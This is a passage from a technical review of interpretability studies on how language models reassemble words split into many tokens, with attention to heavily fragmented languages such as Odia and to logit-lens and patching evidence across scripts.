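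The table also weakens the claim that the delay levels off as words are split into more tokens. Only Llama-2-7B was tested beyond four tokens. The fourth token added no delay in that model and one layer of delay each in Gemma, Pythia and OPT. In GPT-J, the third token added one layer and the fourth added three. In BLOOM, the third added five and the fourth added seven. In GPT-Neo, each added three. Levelling off is therefore well supported for Llama-2-7B and likely for several other models, but it isn't a general rule.

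In the three Pythia models, $r$ appears to be a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of depth, as noted earlier. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL also fit a fixed number for two-token words, since both reach 80% at layer 7 even though XL has twelve more layers. The two OPT models fit a fixed share better, reaching 80% at 29% and 31% of their depth. The Pythia result is probably more relevant because Pythia uses rotary encoding, which is now very common.

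It is uncertain why learned positions should be slower. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with rotary encoding can pick out the preceding token in a single step, whereas a model with learned positions needs an earlier step to identify it, but they did not test this. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) complicate the explanation in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They examined the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, without running it on any text. They broke the first layer's attention scores into six parts that depend on the tokens, their positions, or both.

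The parts that depend only on position favoured nearby tokens, while the part that depends only on the two tokens favoured combinations that form words. When the current token was *iens*, one head gave its highest score, out of 50,257 possible earlier tokens, to *sap* (as in *sapiens*) and its second-highest to *Al* (as in *Aliens*). GPT-2 can therefore favour the right fragments in its first layer. But favouring nearby tokens is less precise than selecting the one directly before, so the two findings may be compatible. Kamoda and colleagues also note that a word that is a single token doesn't need to be combined with its neighbours in this way, and they have not found what switches the process off.

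### Reading the word out of its last fragment

In an earlier paper, posted in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025, Kaplan and colleagues looked for representations of whole words in the model's vectors. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A classifier took the vector at the last token of each word or nonword, found the four most similar vectors in its training set, and checked whether those came from words or nonwords.

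The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers. The two groups separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% in layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last fragment of longer words, so the result depended on having the complete word, not just a familiar sequence of tokens.

This shows that the model recognizes that something is a word, but not that it recognizes which word it is. To test that, Kaplan and colleagues randomly split whole-token words into two to five pieces and preceded each word with 100 tokens of its original text. They compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input vectors, which represent whole tokens at the start of processing. The ordinary logit lens would show the next word instead. When *cats* was split into *ca* + *ts*, for example, they counted it as retrieved if the vector at *ts* was closest to the input vector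 of *cats*. Retrieval was high from layer 8 and peaked above 80% in layer 15. In total, 93.2% of the words were retrieved in at least one layer.

Naturally split words such as *unhappiness* have no input vector of their own, so this comparison can't work for them. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching. As in the *Layla* experiment, the prompt of the second run asks the model to put the inserted vector's content into words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to follow the name *Alexander the Great* through the layers. The vector at *Great* first led the model to describe Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

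Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model with "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the X with the vector of the last fragment. They counted a word as retrieved if the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word. The retrieval rate rose sharply around layers 3 and 4, reached 64% for vectors from layers 5 to 7, and then fell. The model could not repeat 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the vector came from.

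They also tested whether the feed-forward blocks are necessary, using words such as *eating* split into *eat* + *ing*. They identified the blocks whose output matched the whole word, about 5% of the layers, and deleted that output. Retrieval dropped from 85% to 18%, while deleting the output of the same number of random blocks made almost no difference. When asked for the capitals of countries, Llama-2-7B was right 95% of the time if the country's name was whole and 88% if it had been split in two. For the split names, deleting the matching feed-forward output reduced accuracy to 41%, and deleting random output reduced it to 74%.

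Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model looks up words in an inner lexicon stored in its feed-forward blocks. Busigin and Pinter dispute that this is a lookup. When they gradually increased the strength of the feed-forward output in layer 1, canonicity rose smoothly, without the jump they would expect from a lookup that either finds an entry or doesn't. But an average over many words can hide jumps that occur at different strengths for different words. On either view, the model needs to have learned the particular combination of fragments, and extra layers can't make up for it if it hasn't.

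### Four depths for the same model

The two papers report depths from layer 2 to layer 15 for the same model. Much of this range arises because the tests use different criteria for success.

| Test in Llama-2-7B | Words | What counts as success | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying between split words | whole-token words in two pieces | later layers can complete the word | 80% of the gap closed by layer 2 |
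| Patchscopes | naturally split words | the model can repeat the word | rises at 3–4, peaks at 5–7 |
| Word or nonword | naturally split words | similar vectors also belong to words | separate at 2–6, peak at 13 |
| Match with input vectors | whole-token words in two to five pieces | the whole word is the closest match | high from 8, peak at 15 |

The copying test shows when the information has arrived. After Busigin and Pinter insert the vector at layer 2, the model has 28 more layers to turn it into something like the whole word before they measure the result, so a word could pass the test even if it was still incomplete at layer 2.

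Matching against input vectors is a stricter test than necessary. The vector at *ts* starts as the input vector of *ts*, and every layer only adds to it. *Cats* becomes the closest match once these additions outweigh the starting vector, but later layers may well be able to use the word before then. There is also no obvious reason for a vector in layer 15 to resemble an input vector.

Patchscopes can detect a word too early or miss one that is there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information that the vector didn't contain. Kaplan and colleagues insert the vector at the start of the second run, so it goes through all 32 layers again. These layers may complete a word that was only half assembled, which would make it appear too early. But the first layer also processes the vector as if it were an ordinary input, so a vector from layer 20 might represent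 the word well and still fail to produce it. This could explain why retrieval falls after layer 7.

In the layer-budget argument, reassembly ($r$) ends when later layers of the same run can use the word. The copying test gives a lower limit for that point and Patchscopes a rough upper limit, so for short English words in Llama-2-7B it probably falls between layers 2 and 7. Counting layer 0, reassembly would then take three to eight layers. With eight layers for output, 16 to 21 of the model's 32 layers would remain, compared with 24 if reassembly took no layers.

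The real loss is probably smaller, because whole words use the early layers too. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last fragment of a two-token word attends strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2 and much less afterwards. Whole words showed a similar but weaker peak in attention to the preceding word. This suggests that a whole word may not be ready for shared processing at layer 0. If so, the loss from splitting is only the number of extra layers a split word needs.

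### Words spelled out letter by letter

The most extreme way to split an English word is into single characters, which resembles what happens to an Odia word when the tokenizer knows only its characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split multiple-choice questions this way and gave them to three models. In each layer, they listed the five tokens whose input vectors best matched the model's vector at each character position. A token from the normally split question counted as recovered if it appeared on any of that layer's lists. In the best layer, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and the test.

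Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models need the recovered words. From a chosen layer onwards, they removed the part of each vector that pointed towards the word its characters belonged to. Accuracy fell steeply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began later. Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Yet removing the words no longer mattered once the early layers had passed, even though most words had only just become readable. This supports the view that a late match with an input vector exaggerates how late the word becomes available to the model.

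Attention between the characters of a word was also necessary in the early layers. When Yang and colleagues blocked it for the letters of *France* in a question about the country's capital, the probability of *Paris* fell from nearly 1 to 0.18, and *Rome*, *Berlin* and *Madrid* became likely instead. The model still predicted capitals but no longer reliably identified the country.

Longer tokens were harder to recover in some models. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens and 39% of those with five or more characters, whereas Gemma-2-9B recovered over 80% of both. These figures measure whether a model recovers a word at all, not how many extra layers it needs. They also do not predict how well a model answers. On the easier of two sets of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy when the text was spelled out, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered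 70% and lost 35.8 points. Recovery and accuracy were more closely linked within a model family, where the larger Qwen and Gemma models recovered more words in their early layers than the smaller ones and lost less accuracy.

### Words that are lost instead of late

All these experiments use English words, and those in the main study also exist as single tokens. *Table* appears as one token many times in Llama-2's training data, so the model already has a well-developed representation of it. Most Odia words have no such token, and the training data contains far less text from which to learn them. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method excludes rare words, technical terms and names, for which reassembly arguably matters most. The artificial splits might also bias the results the other way, by making reassembly look slower than it is for common words in an over-segmented language.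 *Ta* + *ble* almost never occurs in training, whereas a naturally split word always appears in the same pieces, so the model can learn to combine them.

Evidence suggests that the process is at least similar for naturally split words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to identify the token at a position, and the tokens just before it, from the vector at that position in Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. This information disappeared in the early layers at the last fragment of split words, but not at other tokens. For example, Llama-2 splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. Feucht and colleagues think that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the word. They looked for the loss between layers 1 and 9, a range that includes the peak of the Patchscopes results.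 However, the effect is not a reliable way to find words. A score based on it picked out fewer than 2% of the split words in the text they examined with Llama-2-7B, so the model may combine the fragments of many words without leaving a clear trace of this kind.

The layer-budget argument rests on the assumption that the model eventually completes every word and that fragmentation only delays this. That may be wrong, since Patchscopes never retrieved 22.6% of words, although the method could have missed some. Busigin and Pinter provide stronger evidence. They took the best and worst fifths of split words by canonicity and looked for a single direction in the vector at layer 2 that would separate them. Given one word from each group, position along this direction ranked the two correctly 94% of the time, and 97% when the words appeared in sentences. The worst splits were already recognizable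 at layer 2, and the remaining layers did not repair them. A deeper model would help little with such words unless it was also better at recognizing the fragments. If over-segmented languages contain more of these words than English does, part of the harm from fragmentation would come from words that the model misreads regardless of how many layers remain.

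## Reassembly in heavily fragmented languages

Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B reassembles short English words in only a few layers. The layer-budget argument holds only if reassembly takes noticeably more layers in a language like Odia.

Mehta and colleagues, who computed the token ratios given earlier, have run the broadest search for reassembled words outside English. It covers fourteen languages, with both high- and low-resource ones in Latin and in other scripts, and mainly uses Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used it to develop FragMend, a method for adding new tokens to a model's vocabulary. If a model already puts a word together internally, the word is a good candidate for a new token, and a vector from inside the model can serve as that token's starting vector.

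### How the search works

For each language, Mehta and colleagues took 1,000 or 10,000 text sequences and listed the words that occurred at least five times but had no token of their own. They ran each word through the model, saved the vector at every fragment and every layer, and inserted each vector into a Patchscopes prompt in the same language. They also looked for parts of words. A string that runs from fragment $i$ to fragment $j$ counts as recovered if

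$$S_{i:j} = \bigvee_{l=1}^{L} \text{Match}\left(y_j^{(l)},\, t_{i:j}\right)$$

is true. Here $t_{i:j}$ is the string, $y_j^{(l)}$ is the text that the model writes when it receives the vector of fragment $j$ from layer $l$, and the large symbol means that a match in any one of the $L$ layers is enough. In a 48-layer model, a word of nine fragments takes 432 separate runs.

The formula measures whether a model recovers a word, but not at which layer. Mehta and colleagues note the earliest layer where recovery works, because they build the new token's vector from it, but they don't compare these layers across languages. Their English data would also make a poor baseline, because Qwen3 already has tokens for nearly all common English words. This left only 3 English candidates in the smaller text sample and 97 in the larger one, compared with 522 and 4,253 for Odia.

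### Prefixes before whole words

The models tended to recover the beginning of a word before the whole word, such as *Lay* at the first layer and *Layla* at the fifth. Mehta and colleagues saw this order in several languages, including English and Gujarati, so models seem to reassemble words in broadly the same way even in languages with little training text.

This order doesn't show how quickly the number of layers needed grows with the number of fragments. *Lay* would come first whether the model added one token at a time or merged tokens in pairs. Testing a word of eight fragments could distinguish these possibilities. Each longer prefix would appear one layer after the previous one if the model added tokens one at a time, while pairwise merging would complete the prefixes of five to eight fragments together. The four layers between *Lay* and *Layla* are close to the three extra layers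 needed for a third token in Llama-2-7B, but the four-layer figure comes from one name, and the two tests differ.

The order also doesn't prove that the model builds *Layla* out of *Lay*, because *Lay* is a common English word that the model might recognize at that position whatever comes next. Damaging the middle positions of split words, as Busigin and Pinter did in English, would show whether the model uses the prefixes to build whole words in Gujarati.

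Mehta and colleagues found two to three times as many new vocabulary items in many languages when they counted parts of words as well as whole words. With these items, the tokenizer needed 47% fewer tokens for text the model had written in Odia, 40% fewer in Gujarati, 38% fewer in Hindi and 11% fewer in Serbian. The reduction was smaller in Serbian because Qwen3 splits Serbian text less. Qwen3 evidently recognizes many Odia strings that are missing from its tokenizer's vocabulary.

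### Late words and lost words

The layer-budget argument concerns words that a model reassembles late, not words it never learned to recognize. The table illustrates the difference with invented figures for English and two other languages, A and B.

| Share of words recovered by | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Language A | 10% | 45% | 80% | 80% |
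| Language B | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The model recovers as many words in language A as in English, but in later layers. In language B, it fails to recover many words. Of the words it does recover, it recovers 80% by layer 5 in B, compared with 75% in English. An average over recovered words would make B look faster than English, because it would include only the words the model has learned best. A fair comparison of depth also has to report how many words the model fails to recover.

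The published evidence is mostly about lost words. According to Mehta and colleagues, at least a third of the candidate words in low-resource languages never appeared at any layer, and smaller models lost far more. For naturally split English words in Llama-2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues put the share at 22.6%. The real gap is probably wider than these figures suggest. An English word without its own token is usually rare, whereas Mehta and colleagues' candidates include many of the commonest words in Odia or Burmese. (Burmese complicates the count, since it puts spaces between phrases more often than between words, and a candidate may be longer than one word.)

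Lack of training text explains much of this. Success was generally lower with 10,000 sequences than with 1,000, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to the rarer words in a larger sample. The language, tokenizer and model were the same in both cases, although rarer words also tend to be longer. The low-resource group includes Scottish Gaelic, which has a Latin script and a token ratio of only 2.41, along with Odia and Burmese. In languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori, the recovered vectors also made poor starting points for new tokens. Mehta and colleagues think the model's internal representations of these languages are weak.

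The model may have read some of the lost words correctly but failed to write them out. To pass the test, it has to produce the word token by token, and words in heavily fragmented languages take more tokens. If it got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 86% of three-token words but only 63% of nine-token words. A model that had reassembled every Odia word perfectly could then still fail on more than a third of them. The real effect should be smaller, because later tokens are usually easier to predict than the first, but it still makes models look worse at reading heavily fragmented languages than they are.

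### Larger models recover more

Mehta and colleagues also ran the search in four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, on Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese. They measured token reduction, the share of tokens that a text no longer needs once the recovered items are in the vocabulary. It generally rose with model size, except for a dip at 4 billion parameters. They say small models do worse because many languages compete for fewer parameters and because having fewer layers "reduces the search space for detokenization".

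The second reason resembles the layer-budget argument, but it can be read in two ways. A model with fewer layers may have less room to reassemble a word. It also gives researchers fewer vectors to test, and because one match at any layer is enough, a deeper model has more chances of a match for each word. The trend also doesn't separate the effect of depth from the other advantages of size. It would help to compare models of equal size but different depth, or to count only matches in the first 20 layers of each model.

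The dip at 4 billion parameters illustrates how much the results depend on the prompt. Mehta and colleagues examined small samples of Gujarati and Odia words that only the 2-billion model or only the 4-billion model had recovered. Only the 4-billion model had been trained to write out its reasoning, and it often began to do so, or made up instructions, instead of repeating the word. This happened at one or more layers for nearly half of the Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, but never in the 2-billion model. About 90% of the 2-billion model's outputs followed the repetition pattern, compared with about 65% of the 4-billion model's.

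Mehta and colleagues consider this explanation preliminary, and the 4-billion-parameter model wrote this kind of text both for words it recovered and for words it missed. If the explanation is right, some words were counted as lost only because the model replied in the wrong format.

### From bytes to characters to words

Byte fallback adds a step that English words never need. The nine bytes of ଫୁଲ, the Odia word for "flower", are as follows in the hexadecimal notation that programmers use:

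| Character | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ଫ (*ph*) | E0 | AC | AB |
| ୁ (*u*) | E0 | AD | 81 |
| ଲ (*l*) | E0 | AC | B2 |

The first byte carries almost no information, because the scripts of Hindi, Gujarati, Thai and several other languages share it. The second byte narrows the choice to half of the Odia block, and only the third identifies the character. A model that receives single bytes has to combine three of them to identify *ph*, and then combine three characters to identify the word for "flower". An English word needs only the second step, even when it is split into single letters, because each letter is one byte.

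Assembling characters before words need not take more rounds of communication than merging bytes directly into words. With pairwise merging, it takes two rounds to combine three bytes into a character and two more to combine three characters into a word. Merging all nine bytes directly also takes four rounds. Any extra layers would be needed for recognition, since the feed-forward blocks have to identify the characters before the word. A model might also learn to recognize frequent words directly from their bytes.

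A rough calculation suggests that Qwen3 needs this step mainly for Odia, because most Odia characters probably reach the model in parts, while most Hindi characters arrive whole. An English token covers about four or five characters on average, and the Odia translations are about as long in characters as the English ones, so Odia's token ratio of 9.79 means about two tokens per character. Hindi's ratio of 4.46 means about one. Pairwise merging predicted from the token ratios alone that Odia words would be complete one layer after Hindi words. If identifying characters takes a layer or more, the gap would be larger.

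Scripts seem to divide fairly sharply into those that tokenizers break into bytes and those they don't. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) measured how many tokens text in 169 scripts needs with four tokenizers, and found two separate groups instead of a gradual rise. It inferred byte fallback from these measurements, classifying a script as affected if it needed many tokens with all four. Languages with plenty of text can be affected too. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) reports that Llama-2's tokenizer falls back to bytes for a significant part of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. One Chinese character can then become three tokens, such as E4, B8 and AD in an example from *Beyond Perplexity* (2026).

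Models can learn this step with enough practice. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes retraining a 27-billion-parameter model to work with single bytes instead of its usual tokens. Its predictions of English text returned to their original quality within the first 100 training steps. Its predictions of Chinese text took until the end of the second of two training stages to recover, and finished slightly better than the original. The difference makes sense if English only required the model to build words from letters, which Yang and colleagues found models can partly do without retraining, while Chinese also required it to build characters from bytes. The retrained model could write out 12,126 characters, many of them rare, about as accurately as the original.

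This measured prediction, so it doesn't show how many layers the model uses to process bytes. But the slow recovery of Chinese ended with more training, and a language with as little text as Odia may never provide that much.

### Arabic and Turkish

Harrasse and colleagues provide the most detailed layer-by-layer evidence for a single fragmented language, Arabic. They found that the layers up to layer 3 reassembled words. Their tokenizer produced 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. This difference of less than half a token is too small to account for several layers, even if each additional token requires a full layer.

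Arabic and English differ more in the fragments themselves. Harrasse and colleagues counted 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. Arabic also scored lower on how well token boundaries match the boundaries between meaningful parts of words, at 0.10 against 0.42 for English. For example, English *reading* became *read* + *ing*, while the Arabic for "the radar" became *al-r* + *ad* + *ar*, which attaches the first letter of the noun to the article. Poor splits might therefore delay a model more than numerous ones. However, in the English experiments, some splits at meaningful boundaries were harder to undo than meaningless ones.

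Harrasse and colleagues don't report the layer by which English words are reassembled, so their result does not show that Arabic takes longer. Their models also use learned position vectors. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, models with such vectors took 5 to 10 layers to reassemble two-token English words, so four layers would not be unusual even for English. A model with rotary encoding might reassemble the same Arabic words sooner.

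After further training on Arabic or German, more early-layer features corresponded to assembled words, although the model had no more layers than before. This fits the view that reassembly depends on what a model has learned. Further training on Chinese had the opposite effect, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model handles Chinese more by memorization than by applying rules.

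Fragmented languages in Latin script would be especially informative, because they separate the effect of fragmentation from that of script and mostly avoid the byte step. Turkish is a good candidate because it builds long words by adding suffixes, as in *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers on vectors from different layers to identify a word's dictionary form and its inflection, in Turkish as well as English.

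Such classifiers can miss a delay in reassembly. For English words in Llama-3-8B, they identified the inflection with 91% accuracy at the shallowest depth and 98% at the best depth. An ending such as *-ing* often has its own token at the last position, so a classifier can identify the inflection before the model has assembled the word. The dictionary form is a better test because it usually depends on the earlier fragments, but a classifier may still pick up traces of those fragments when the model hasn't assembled the word.

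### The comparison that nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared the layer at which words are complete with the fertility of their language. Mehta and colleagues' method already produces the necessary data, because it finds the first layer $\ell_{\min}(w)$ at which each word $w$ can be recovered. One could fit these layers to

$$\ell_{\min}(w) = a + b \log_2 k_w + c \log f_w + g$$

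where $k_w$ is the number of tokens in the word, $f_w$ is its frequency in the training data, and $g$ is a separate constant for each language. If models merge tokens in pairs and each round takes one layer, $b$ should be about 1. If fragmentation alone causes the delay, $g$ should be close to zero for every language. A large $g$ for Odia would mean that its words are late for some other reason, such as the byte step. The fit would have to treat lost words as words without a known layer, because leaving them out would create the illusion in the table above.

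Training frequencies are hard to obtain for most models, but pairs of languages can partly replace them. The token ratios for Qwen3 suggest three:

| Languages (token ratio) | Similar in | Different in |
|---|---|---|
| Persian (2.62), Hindi (4.46) | non-Latin script, high resources | fragmentation |
| Hungarian (2.13), Scottish Gaelic (2.41) | Latin script, fragmentation | resources |
| Hungarian (2.13), Persian (2.62) | high resources, fragmentation | script |

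If the layer-budget argument is right, Hindi words should be complete noticeably later than Persian ones, and the other two pairs should show little difference. If Scottish Gaelic words were complete much later than Hungarian ones, training text would matter more than the tokenizer.

Researchers could also run an experiment within Hindi, because Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps many Hindi words whole. They could split those words on purpose and copy vectors between runs, as Busigin and Pinter did in English. Each split word could be compared with its whole-word vector, and the model wouldn't have to spell anything out. If Hindi words needed more layers than English words with the same number of pieces, the number of pieces could not explain the difference.

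## What lens readings show across languages and scripts

Most of the layer-by-layer evidence on languages other than English comes from the logit lens. It tracks the word a model is about to write, so it measures when that word appears in the target language, not when the model understood the question. In many readings, a word in Hindi, Russian or Chinese appears only in the last third of the layers, often after an English word with the same meaning. This superficially resembles the delay that the layer-budget argument predicts.

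### English in the middle, Chinese at the end

Wendler and colleagues took the first readings of this kind. They tested Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, on three tasks, each with one obvious next word. The translation prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and is given as a gift. The researchers applied the lens to the last token of the prompt at every layer and compared the probability of the Chinese answer with that of its English equivalent.

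In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family. In the 80-layer Llama-2 model, no language dominated up to layer 40, English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated from layer 71.

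The lens can show only a limited amount about how the model reassembles words from tokens, because its readings carry little information in the first half of the layers. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and a uniform guess among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits. The lens readings had an entropy of about 14 bits in the first half of the layers and only 1 to 2 bits once English dominated. Llama-2-7B probably completes short English words between layers 2 and 7. If it completed Hindi words four layers later, the delay would still fall within the first half, where the lens shows almost nothing.

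Wendler and colleagues deliberately chose Chinese answers that were single tokens. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words with a token of their own whose English translations also had one. The late onset of Chinese therefore can't come from having to write the answer in several pieces. They then translated the words into other languages, where far fewer had their own token:

| Answer language | Words in the repetition task | Words with their own token | Share |
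|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

For words of several tokens, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word:

$$P_j(\text{language}) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w)} P\left(x_{i+1} = t \mid h_i^{(j)}\right)$$

For *flower*, the set $\text{Start}(w)$ includes *f*, *fl*, *flow* and *flower*. With this measure, a nine-token Odia word would count as present once its first token was likely, even if the model had not yet determined the other eight.

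For almost every language and model size, the lens readings showed noise in the early layers, English in the middle and the target language at the end. Russian answers, most of which needed several tokens, followed the same pattern as single-token Chinese ones. However, Wendler and colleagues present these results as curves and don't list an onset layer for each language, so Russian could still have been a layer or two later.

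The only exception among the main languages was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose together with English or even before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a word has its own token. Their results for Estonian don't fit this well. Only one Estonian word in 99 had its own token, but Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers in the repetition task. In the translation task, Estonian appeared only in the final layers, after English. Llama-2-7B translated into Estonian correctly less often than into the other languages, and it failed the Estonian cloze task completely.

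### The same language in two scripts

People often write Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam in Latin letters, so researchers can change the script of an answer without changing its language or meaning. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had the 42-layer Gemma-2 9B translate French words into Malayalam and Tamil. The model answered in the native script in one version of the task and in romanized form (Latin letters) in the other.

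English words appeared in the middle layers in both versions and remained until the last few layers. Answers in the native script began to appear at layer 40, and romanized answers appeared one or two layers earlier. The result was the same in Telugu, Gujarati and Hindi. Saji and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-2 13B. When the model translated "flower" into Malayalam, the romanized pieces *push* (from *pushpam*) and *poo*, another word for "flower", appeared one or two layers before the first native character.

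Script therefore made only a small difference to the onset. Romanized answers also appeared very late, at layer 38 or 39 of 42, although they used the same letters as English. Part of the small difference may come from the measure, because Saji and colleagues also counted every token that could begin the answer, including single letters, and a *p* in Latin script begins far more words than the corresponding Malayalam character. The romanized curves rose earlier but less steeply, as one would expect if the first increase came partly from these ambiguous tokens.

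### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Romanized pieces also appear when the model writes in a native script. When Llama-2 7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, the correct answer was दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*). Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently showed pieces such as *w*, *aza* and *j* at the positions where the model was about to write the matching Hindi characters. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization.

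To measure how common it is, they romanized each answer and looked for its pieces in the last ten layers while the model wrote the word token by token. For the first token, they accepted any beginning of the romanized word, for the last token any ending, and for the tokens in between any part. A layer counted as romanized at a given step if one of these pieces had a probability above 0.1. They excluded words whose romanized pieces overlapped with the English or native-script ones. The latent fraction of layer $j$ is then

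$$F(j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{j,t}^{(i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of words, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in word $i$, and $r_{j,t}^{(i)}$ is 1 if layer $j$ was romanized when the model wrote token $t$ and 0 otherwise. If romanized pieces appear at layer 38 for two of a word's four tokens, the word contributes 0.5 to the fraction for that layer.

Saji and colleagues measured latent romanization in Gemma-2 9B across seven languages. It appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. Where it appeared, it generally became more frequent shortly before the final layers. Individual readings in Greek, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic looked similar to those in the first six languages.

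The fraction of cases in which romanized pieces appeared in the lens readings at a given layer also depended strongly on the token's position within the word. In most languages, it was between 0 and 0.01 for the first token and between 0 and 0.2 for the last. Latent romanization occurs, but it is far from a regular stage that every word passes through. The comparisons of target-language onset use only the first token, where latent romanization is rarest.

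Romanized pieces are more common in transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had five models transliterate about 130 Malayalam words into Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek. Neither the input nor the output contained the answer in Latin letters, yet all five models showed romanized pieces in their last ten layers. This happened for every target script, and at higher rates than Saji and colleagues had found in the other tasks. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, for example, the pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* of *kaduva* appeared between layers 20 and 40. Greek words gave the same pattern.

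The two studies share an author and a method, so they are not fully independent. The task may also encourage romanization, since sound is the natural link between two spellings of a word. Gurgurov and colleagues treat their readings as evidence of what one can decode from a layer, not as proof that the model needs the romanized form.

Both studies point out that lens readings are hard to interpret when a tokenizer splits characters into bytes. Gurgurov and colleagues chose Llama-2-13B for their illustration because it has whole tokens for Devanagari characters, which the Llama-3 tokenizer often splits. The problem is worse for the most fragmented languages. As the bytes of ଫୁଲ showed, Odia characters start with the same byte as Hindi, Gujarati and Thai characters. If a lens showed that byte at layer 25, it would reveal that the model was about to write one of several Asian scripts, but not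 which script or word. The lens is therefore least informative for languages like Odia and Burmese, which matter most to the layer-budget argument, and these studies report no onset layers for either language.

### Two onset maps

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) gives the most precise onset layers, using both the lens and patching. Qian and Scherrer worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For the lens readings, they added up the probabilities of all tokens in a given script, and separately those of English function words such as "the" and "of", rather than following individual words. The model translated whole sentences from English, and they applied the lens at the last position of the prompt, just before the translation began.

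| Output language | What the lens counts | Early reading | Rise | Late reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nynorsk | all Latin-script tokens | about 0.50 up to layer 15 | 0.56 at layer 16, 0.81 at layer 17 | 0.94 at layer 19 |
| Nynorsk | English function words | 0.01 at layer 16 | peaks at 0.47 at layer 22 | 0.03 at layer 33 |
| Russian | all Cyrillic tokens | 0.05–0.10 up to layer 23 | 0.38 at layer 24 | 0.97 at layer 33 |

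Chinese characters also rose at layer 24. Latin script appeared eight layers, or almost a quarter of the model's depth, before Cyrillic and Chinese script. Alone, this would suggest that the model is much slower in languages with non-Latin scripts.

But at layer 16, much of the probability went to English, as the second row shows, and the Latin letters were not yet Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. To find out when the predictions became specific to one language, Qian and Scherrer looked at letters that distinguish closely related languages. Nynorsk uses *æ* and *ø* where Swedish uses *ä* and *ö*, and Russian and Ukrainian each have letters that the other lacks. These letters separated only from layer 24. By this measure, Nynorsk appeared no earlier than Russian or Chinese, even though it uses Latin script and Latin letters had appeared eight layers earlier.

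The source sentence was in English in every row of the table, so the source language does not explain the differences. The prompts did vary, though, because each began with five sample translations into the output language.

The second map uses patching at the same position. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as English to Chinese and English to Khmer. They copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. If the model then wrote Chinese instead of Khmer, the copied vector already contained the choice of language in a form that the later layers used. For each sentence, they recorded the first layer at which patching made at least half of the distinguishing characters in the output belong to the new language. The onset for a pair of languages is the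 median of these layers over the sentences that switched.

In Gemma-3-4B, the switch to English began between layers 15 and 17, and 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. Switches to other languages mostly began between layers 22 and 24 and succeeded less often. At most 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and 42% from Khmer to Hindi. Pairs involving Kashmiri, which the model translates very poorly, were an exception because almost any copied vector could override Kashmiri from layer 17.

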